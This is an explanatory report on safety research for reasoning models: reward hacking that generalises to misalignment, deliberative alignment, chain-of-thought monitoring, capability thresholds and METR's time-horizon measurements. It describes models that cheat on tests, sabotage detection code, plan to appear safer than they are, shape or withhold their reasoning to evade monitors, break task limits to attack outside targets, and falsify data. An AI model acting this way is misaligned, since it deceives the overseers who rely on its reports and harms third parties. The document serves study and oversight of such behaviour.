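The debate in the comments on Demski's essay was more about how fast things would get worse. One commenter ranked designs from safest to most dangerous: pretrained models with light RLHF, reasoning models with measures to keep the chain of thought honest, reasoning models without such measures, and models that reason in internal states instead of text. They feared that the more dangerous designs were also more capable and that companies would move down the list. Others expected models to keep reasoning in English because o1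 seemed to rely on what it had learned about language in pretraining to decide when to backtrack. Someone suggested rewarding readable reasoning, but Demski doubted that this would help, since text can look normal to a judge and still contain patterns that only the model uses. Later experiments on monitorability examined how readable the reasoning has remained.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

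Brandes and Demski argued mostly from how the training works. In November 2025, 14 months after o1, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early with a code that signals success, so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing ones they knew to be vulnerable to cheating.

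The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly on tests unrelated to passing code checks. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its responses to a simple question about its goals, it planned in its private reasoning to appear safer than it was.

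Ordinary RLHF then fixed only part of the problem. The model behaved well in conversations that resembled the RLHF prompts but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only the conversations would have concluded that the training had fixed the problem. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

The set-up makes cheating easier than usual because the researchers supplied both the knowledge and the weak environments. They also did not release the model. The result shows that a narrow fault in a checker can have broad effects, but it is only weak evidence of how often this happens in models that people use. Still, developers can't expect to find every fault in thousands of environments, and METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, has caught released models cheating on its tasks.

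Reasoning training can weaken safety even when models don't cheat. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that safety training could restore reasoning models' lost refusals of harmful requests, but it also reduced their reasoning accuracy.

### Teaching a reasoning model the rules

OpenAI published its own fix in December 2024, three months after o1. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) trained reasoning models to recall written safety rules and reason about how the rules apply before answering. In earlier safety training, models had to infer the rules from examples of good and bad answers.

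The method starts with a reasoning model that has had no special safety training. The developers put the relevant rules in its prompts and collect answers whose chain of thought refers to them. A second model, also given the rules, filters out poor examples. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being given them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the rules scores the answers. The developers don't show it the chain of thought, because rewarding safe-looking reasoning could teach the model to hide unsafe reasoning. Some of the people who defended o1 in the Brandes thread had recommended the same precaution.

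Deliberative alignment uses the new paradigm to fix problems that the paradigm itself may cause. A reasoning model has room to consult a rule before it answers, unlike a model that only predicts the next token of an answer. But the final stage of training depends on a learned judge, which the model can exploit as it can any reward model.

The best-known later test is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. The researchers taught o3 and o4-mini a set of principles against covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Across a wide range of tests that differed from the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

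That is a roughly thirtyfold reduction, but part of it may have occurred because the models suspected they were being tested. After the training, they mentioned this possibility more often in their reasoning, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself lowered the rate of covert actions. It is harder to say how they would behave when they saw no sign of a test. Some of the remaining failures were also serious, so a low average doesn't show whether the method would be safe enough for a much more capable agent.

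### How much of the predictor is left

The strict assumption, that a powerful model would have no training beyond prediction and light tuning, stopped being true with o1. Researchers were already rewarding language models for correct answers in 2022, before either plan appeared, so there had been warning. It is less clear whether the looser assumption, that a model's character comes mainly from human text, has also failed.

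One reason to think it survived is that models learn slowly from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns from every token, while in reinforcement learning it may get a single pass or fail after thousands of tokens. Charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3 suggest how much this matters. On AIME, a mathematics competition, o1's accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement-learning compute, and from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, so these factors come from the spacing of the scale. At those slopes, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

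Much of the improvement in early reasoning models therefore came from letting them write for longer, which reinforcement learning had taught them to do productively. The reinforcement learning behind o1 probably added only about 1% to the compute of pretraining. But a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Lambert also thinks reinforcement learning now contributes more than Yann LeCun's old metaphor implies, in which it is the cherry on a cake made of other kinds of learning.

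The amount of compute used to train a model is also a poor measure of its character. In the worked example, changing β takes the model from almost never cheating to almost always cheating, and the formula doesn't require this change to take a lot of compute. Anthropic's model still had nearly everything it learned from pretraining when it started to sabotage code.

The same experiment nevertheless provides the best evidence for the predictor view. MacDiarmid and colleagues repeated the training with a line added to the prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards can't explain this difference because they were the same. The model probably learned from human writing during pretraining that people who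 cheat against instructions tend to be dishonest in other ways, while people who exploit a loophole with permission do not, and the reward brought out that association.

Hubinger and colleagues asked a similar question about RLHF, which was which character a given reward selects from all those the predictor could play. They had hoped for a penalty strong enough to keep that character within safe limits. Developers who have weakened the penalty can still use the prompt to influence which character is selected, as long as the model continues to interpret its training in terms it learned from people.

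## Reading a model's written reasoning, from o1 to GPT-6 Astra

A developer who has trained a model by reinforcement learning needs to find out what behaviour the training brought out. Reasoning models offered an unusually direct way to do this, because a second model, called a monitor, can read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious for the developer to block or investigate.

OpenAI saw early on that reading a model's reasoning could be useful. Pachocki writes that the company hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, the first public version of o1, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it. Customers who could read the reasoning would have complained about parts of it, and OpenAI would have been tempted to train the model to write something more presentable. Hiding the reasoning also made the model harder to copy.

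### Why the reasoning is readable

Earlier language models could also reason step by step when prompted, but their training rewarded all their text, including the reasoning, for looking helpful and harmless. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025 by Tomek Korbak and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explains that reasoning models differ because reinforcement learning scores only their final answers. A model is therefore not penalised for writing "Let's hack" before it cheats, and models have written such things.

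The same training gives a model no reason to write clearly, as Demski had argued about o1. According to the paper, models mostly use words as people do because of pretraining. Monitoring therefore depends on models keeping that habit through a later stage of training that doesn't reward it.

A model has to write down its reasoning when a problem needs more consecutive steps than one pass through its layers allows. On easier problems it may still tend to do so, but it doesn't have to, and a change in training might make it stop. The paper therefore limits its claim, which it calls the "externalized reasoning property", to sufficiently difficult tasks. On these tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and people can by default understand it.

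To base a safety argument on this property, a developer has to show that the model can't do serious harm without written reasoning, and that a monitor would notice a harmful plan once the model wrote it down. Neither is certain, because some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and a model could write down only the innocent part of its thinking.

### What monitors catch and what models leave out

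Early results were good. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes experiments in which GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, as it worked on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective at detecting reward hacking than watching only actions and outputs. It also mattered that a weaker model could do the reading, because developers will want to supervise systems more capable than any monitor they already trust. In 2026, investigators relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

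Other tests showed that the written reasoning can be incomplete. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Sometimes the models gave a plausible argument for the answer without mentioning the hint that had prompted it.

This is a test of faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. A more practical standard is monitorability, meaning whether the reasoning shows what a monitor needs to know. A model that adds two numbers by some internal method of its own might describe the one taught in schools, which would be unfaithful but would hide nothing the monitor needs. Yan and Hewitt (2026) point out in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that hints can also make monitoring look easier than it is. If the prompt and the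 reasoning both mention a Stanford professor's opinion, the monitor only has to match the two, whereas in real training nobody labels the bad influence in advance.

OpenAI's main test suite, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers more situations. Some tests change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the answer. Others use problems with few possible solutions and ask which steps the model took. A third group asks the monitor to predict a property of the result, for example whether a program cheats. In its simplest form, the score is

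score = (share of bad runs flagged) × (share of good runs left alone)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of run scores 0.81. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, and that monitors that can read the chain of thought do much better than those that see only actions.

### Four ways to lose it

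*Chain of Thought Monitorability* appeared 10 months after o1. It supported the new technique but called it "fragile" and described four ways developers could lose it.

More reinforcement learning could make a model's written reasoning less readable. People had written or judged nearly all the data that shaped a model in pretraining and RLHF, but in older experiments, models trained only on outcomes had drifted away from ordinary language.

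Developers could also grade a model's reasoning to make it shorter, tidier or free of offensive content, and the model can meet such demands by changing what it writes instead of what it does. The paper didn't reject grading outright, because grading might also teach models to reason more safely. Anthropic has disclosed that it accidentally put training pressure on its models' reasoning.

Training can also put pressure on the reasoning indirectly. A model produces its reasoning and its answers with the same parameters, so training the answers to look good may change both. Even using a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks could create this pressure over many training runs, because the remaining cheating would be the kind the monitor missed.

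The remaining danger was that models with new architectures might not need to put their reasoning into words at all. The paper cited Geiping and colleagues' looped model as an example.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, if monitorability fell during training, a developer might choose an earlier version of the model.

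### What changed with Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 14 months after the paper. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, stated that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. The overview stressed that the findings came largely from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI pushed the model to escape its monitors.

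That is only partly reassuring, because the fall also appears in ordinary tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, even with no instruction to hide anything. A monitor that read both reasoning and actions, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, generally did worse too. Only the monitor that read just actions did better. Part of that improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, but part came from monitoring errors on Sol.

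Most of the fall happens because Astra writes less, and sometimes writes nothing or almost nothing before it acts. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests. It did not close in a test involving destructive actions or in one where a patient's stated opinion could sway a medical answer. In the medical test, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The hint experiments had found the same fault in much older models.

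Astra can write out less of its reasoning because it needs fewer written steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Sol and Astra competition mathematics problems to answer without written reasoning. Sol solved half of the problems that take people 3.6 minutes, and Astra solved half of those that take 30.9 minutes. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. But if at least half of the increase is real, many tasks that used to require written steps no longer do, and the externalized reasoning property covers fewer tasks than it did in 2025.

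OpenAI also measured controllability, the ability to follow instructions about the form or content of the reasoning. One instruction was to alternate upper-case and lower-case letters throughout. Doing so is harmless, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for a monitor. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the models are best compared at similar lengths. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In AISI's own test, the rates were 48% for Sol and 93% for Astra, and control also weakened over longer stretches.

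Astra sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors when the company told it to avoid detection, but OpenAI found no sign that it could disguise reasoning that a task required.

People can still read most of Astra's written reasoning, but AISI described its style as compressed, with more unclear phrases than before. Some of these would probably make sense in context. Outside testers sometimes depend on summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

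### Better behaviour in a model that is harder to read

OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because it behaved better than Sol in most alignment tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | What the result rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% | Actions |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | Actions |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% | Actions |
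| Caused harmful outcomes in simulated office work, with the default safety instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% | Actions |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 | A monitor's reading of the reasoning |

The last column matters because Astra's reasoning reveals less. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so a model that wrote less could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Tests that count actions avoid this problem, and Astra also does better on those, by wide margins. OpenAI built the reviewer and warning tests after it finished training Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned the right response to them.

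A harder problem is that Astra's reasoning more often showed awareness of being tested, in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra's advantage remained after excluding every case in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness. But the check misses cases where the awareness was not written down, and these may be more common in a model that writes less.

Apollo Research evaluated Astra over three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of Astra's samples showed signs of test awareness. Apollo concluded that, given this level of awareness and the short evaluation period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

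AISI's results were less favourable. Its simulated cybersecurity challenges appeared to leave internet access open by accident, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often wrote that the setting might be a simulation, so it is unclear whether it would attack real targets. The chain of thought was still valuable, because without it AISI could not have seen that Astra had considered the limits of its task before breaking them.

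OpenAI calls a model's underlying alignment the main protection against harm and treats monitoring as an additional layer. That order of priority is reasonable, but monitoring is also one of the ways the company finds out whether its alignment training works. Weaker monitoring therefore also leaves the company less sure that its models are aligned.

### The part played by recurrent depth

Press reports just before the release suggested another explanation for the change. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked the concerns to a looping design. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Kahn, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others mainly feared that competitors would copy the technique and take it further.

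OpenAI has disclosed little about the design. Pachocki said the depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which limits how much looping there can be. Kahn also reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming that Astra uses it. The system card's description of Astra's training does not mention looping.

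OpenAI says in the card that it is confident architectural changes do not explain the rise in controllability. It does not say the same about Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing, which extra depth would more obviously improve. Pachocki went further in his reply to the press reports, attributing the general decline in monitoring to reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI found in November 2026 that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. Pachocki's statement fits that finding only if the changes in Astra had a small effect, and OpenAI has not published a figure that would let outsiders check.

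Raschka argues against singling out looping, because repeating a layer adds hidden computation before the next token, just as adding an ordinary layer does, and does not suppress the chain of thought. A model that loops more may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger conventional model. This seems right at Astra's reported depth, but it would not hold for a model that looped hundreds of times.

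A published measure would settle some of this. Researchers at Google DeepMind have defined "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest chain of consecutive computation a model can do without writing anything readable. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* makes this a specific measure that companies could disclose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, has urged Pachocki to lead work on a common industry standard, which would need technical specifications like this one.

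Other causes remain possible. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning. Yet Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The company was still investigating why. Its November study found that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can raise controllability. The study relied on imperfect proxies for monitorability but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. If so, abandoning recurrent depth would slow the decline in monitorability but not stop it.

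### Flawed rewards and a possible repair

OpenAI's rule against supervising a model's reasoning assumes that unsupervised reasoning will reveal the model's bad behavior. In October 2026, Yan and Hewitt reported testing a case in which it might not. They trained pairs of models on identical prompts, without grading either model's reasoning. They gave one model in each pair a reward that matched the instructions and the other a reward that contradicted them.

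The researchers trained three open models, with about 20 to 120 billion parameters, on each of three tasks. In the first, the prompt set a word limit, and the flawed reward went only to answers that exceeded it. In the second, the model compared two answers that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model wrote programs, and the flawed reward went only to those that passed some tests and failed others.

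On average, the models with flawed rewards produced the unwanted behaviour in 87% of runs, compared with 5% for the models without them. The monitor flagged only 18% of the runs with unwanted behaviour. On the word-limit task, a model could reason at length about staying within the limit and then write three times as many words as allowed.

The monitor didn't have to flag every bad program, because a model with the correct reward also writes some programs that fail part of the tests. For the smallest model, the rate of bad programs was 67% with the flawed reward and 15% with the correct one, so (67 − 15)/67, or about 78%, of the bad programs were due to the flawed reward. Flagging that share would have earned full marks for detection. Even with this allowance, no combination of task and model scored above 0.31 out of 1 on the main measure.

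The experiment is consistent with the 2025 argument about difficult tasks, because writing too many words or preferring Gemini takes no planning, and the model never had to mention the habit in its reasoning. But the experiment does show that keeping graders away from the reasoning isn't enough. The rewards were also unusually perverse. Most real training tasks reward the wrong thing only some of the time, and the result may be weaker there.

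Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what its reward seems to favour. A language model compares outputs with high and low rewards and proposes a description of what is rewarded, such as a preference for Gemini. The researchers keep the description that most helps an untrained model earn reward, add it to the prompts and train again. The model then mentions the real reward in its reasoning, and monitorability rises by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method resembles Anthropic's inoculation prompting. The model still learns the unwanted behaviour, but a developer can see it and correct the reward.

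Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a more general repair, also published in October. They add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows it. For a prompt *x*, the model writes *n* pairs of reasoning *z* and output *o*. The reward for pair *i* is

*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) × [log π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log((1/*n*) Σₖ π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))]

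Here |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output, and π is the probability the model gives to that output after a particular piece of reasoning. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other pieces of reasoning. The average of the four probabilities is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be 0, because a reader could learn nothing about the answer from the reasoning.

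A model could in principle earn this reward by inventing a code. The researchers therefore limit how far the model's output after a given piece of reasoning can differ from what the original model would have produced after the same reasoning, which makes it harder to give old words new meanings. They also focus training on the less informative chains of thought. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

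In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues studied a problem that resembles Astra's main one. They trained a 120-billion-parameter open model to reason more briefly, which made it less monitorable, and then applied the repair. On a set of difficult science questions, the repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On two other sets, it recovered 42% and 24%. They claim to recover "most or all" of the lost monitorability across their experiments, but two of these three figures are below half.

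In another experiment, they started with a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it. After the repair, a monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, and raised false alarms in 3.9% of honest cases. The model also cheated in 27% of cases, down from 86%. When the repair had no limit on changed meanings, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but raised false alarms in 20% of honest cases.

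Unlike OpenAI's practice, the method trains the reasoning directly, though not to make it look innocent. OpenAI says the remedies it is exploring include training that encourages monitorability and monitors that read a model's internal activations. Anwar and colleagues' fix came one month after Astra, but outsiders can apply it only to models they can retrain. The fix also makes written reasoning more informative, but it doesn't make the model depend on that reasoning more. A model that can solve a half-hour problem without writing out its reasoning could still do so after the extra training, and a developer would have to trust that it was still writing its reasoning down.

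## Capability tests and the danger levels tied to them

Developers can test a model's capabilities even when its written reasoning doesn't reveal what it will do. Companies therefore tie their safeguards to capability thresholds. Recent laws in Europe, California and New York also focus on what developers do when they build and release a model. A rule based on a capability threshold depends directly on research, because someone has to build a test that shows whether a model has reached the threshold. The rule becomes hard to apply if that test stops working.

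### From a test to a safeguard

OpenAI's version of this system, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a revision that tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development as well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

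These definitions don't specify a test score. To apply them, testers choose tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, that stand in for the dangerous ability, and record how often the model succeeds. The company then judges whether the results meet the definition of High or Critical, and that judgement determines which safeguards are required.

A capability test run before release has to show what users will be able to get the model to do afterwards. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls it an elicitation failure when a test doesn't show this. It argues that much of AI governance assumes a model's abilities come mainly from the computation and data used in training, in which case one round of tests before release would be enough. That assumption was fair for early language models, which gained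 little from extra computation at inference, but it failed with o1, nine months after OpenAI first published its framework.

### One model, many scores

Suppose a model finds a working attack in 5% of attempts. A test that allows a single attempt would score it at 5%, but an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The true figure would be lower, because real attempts on one target tend to fail for the same reasons.

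Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute measured how much such limits matter. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than usual, summarised their earlier work when it grew too long, and let them submit answers repeatedly. They then plotted the average score against the number of tokens used, *t*:

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ *t*)

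Here *s*ᵢ is the final score of run *i*, κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it reached that score, and the last factor is 1 if κᵢ is within the limit and 0 otherwise. A run that solves a problem after 3 million tokens counts as a failure under a limit of 1 million and as a success under a limit of 10 million.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
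|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The small gains in software engineering came from tests whose usual limits were already high. The cybersecurity result matters most for danger levels. On 71 exercises in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models also scored higher at large budgets, so a limit that was adequate for one generation may understate the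 capabilities of the next.

The tools and software around a model also change its score. Goemans and colleagues note that Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown vulnerability. Building a set-up like this costs little compared with pretraining, and once somebody publishes the method, anyone can copy it. For a test before release to account for this, the developer would have to anticipate all the good set-ups.

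*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), calls this problem "evaluation staleness". Its example is a cybersecurity agent that can run code and search the web. The underlying model scores below the danger threshold when tested alone at a standard budget. But over hundreds of model calls, the agent can map a target's weak points, try attacks and look up newly disclosed vulnerabilities. The example is hypothetical, but the rising cybersecurity scores in AISI's tests make it plausible.

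Caparelli Piochi connects this to two other gaps. Inference scaling can make a model below a training-compute threshold as capable as models above it, and outside auditors often can't see the reasoning behind what a model does. He proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget available per call, test for dangerous abilities at the largest budget they deploy, and log the reasoning in high-risk uses. None of this needs a research breakthrough, but his own example shows that an agent can stay within the per-call limit and simply make more calls. Developers of downloadable models can't control the budget at all.

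*The Inference Gap* also counts companies' responsible scaling policies among the frameworks that assume training determines capability. That description fits a policy that relies on one test before release, but not a definition such as OpenAI's Critical level, which describes what a model can do regardless of how it gained the ability.

### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known test measures how difficult a task AI agents can complete, using the time the task takes a human expert as the measure of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs each model six times on each one, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is

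*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, and so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. It usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

To estimate *h*, METR needs long tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. By its February progress report, METR (2026) considered even the new suite nearly saturated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval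 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. In May, just over three months after releasing the suite, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Small decisions by the testers now had large effects. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. When METR switched to different software for running the tests, the estimate for o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those of older models.

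Steady progress alone would have caused most of this saturation. Going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 16 hours takes about eight doublings. At the 2019 to 2025 average of one doubling every 196 days, models would have reached 16 hours in mid-2027, about 14 months after METR added its notice. The trend has been steeper since 2024, so reasoning models probably account for much of the difference.

Cheating caused a different problem when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimated horizon of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because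 it removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates to nearly seven working weeks.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring whether a model can do the work, but less sense when judging whether it has reached a danger level, because a model that hacks its own test has shown some hacking skill. The paradigm shift probably contributes more to cheating than to saturation, since training against automatic checkers can teach models to exploit them. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

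METR introduced a new test suite in November 2026, about six months after the May notice, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a time horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If that rate continues, making the longest tasks eight times longer would keep the suite useful for less than another year, and measuring the human time for each task would take someone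 eight times as long.

Some critics doubt that the test measures much even when it isn't saturated. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects to its unrealistic tasks and its small, biased sample of people. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work to argue that the tasks models can complete are much shorter in practice than on the test, and that the gap is growing. This is a serious objection to using time horizons to judge self-improvement, because research involves many choices that no program can check. It matters less for cyberattacks, where success is often as clear as in a test.

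### OpenAI's cyber levels

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. It was the first model the company had launched at that level. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the model's parameters. In September, seven months after the first High model, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model.

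This was mainly steady progress in an ability that the framework had covered from the start. Reasoning training and agents no doubt sped it up, but the definition of Critical still applied to Astra without any change.

The phrase "cannot rule out" helps a threshold remain useful when its tests are weak. If testers have to prove that a model is dangerous, a saturated or badly run test delays the safeguards. The same failure brings the safeguards forward when the company has to show that the model is not dangerous, which is the approach OpenAI took with biology in 2025. However, a level reached by default gives less information about the model, and the framework has no level above Critical to distinguish a model already there from a more dangerous successor.

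The July attack on Hugging Face disproved one premise of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards for High models only before deployment, which assumes that they can do little harm while their developer is still testing them, but the attack came from an unreleased model during a test. Such an attack takes a model that can act over many steps with tools, so the premise failed because of the shift towards agents. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.

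OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published four months after the attack, describes part of the fix. Models must now pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to use by employees to public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These measures make the outcome depend less on a single score, though a safety case still needs evidence of what the model can do.

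### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's abilities. The February 2026 version dropped this promise, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

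A pause would have protected people from a dangerous model in 2026 just as it would have in 2023, so no new way of building AI had made the old promise technically obsolete. The change came from competition, because pausing alone would now put the company at a greater disadvantage. The rewrite also put more weight on published plans and risk reports, which give outsiders more information but commit the company to less.

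The policy still has thresholds, including one for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In November 2026, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none to faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

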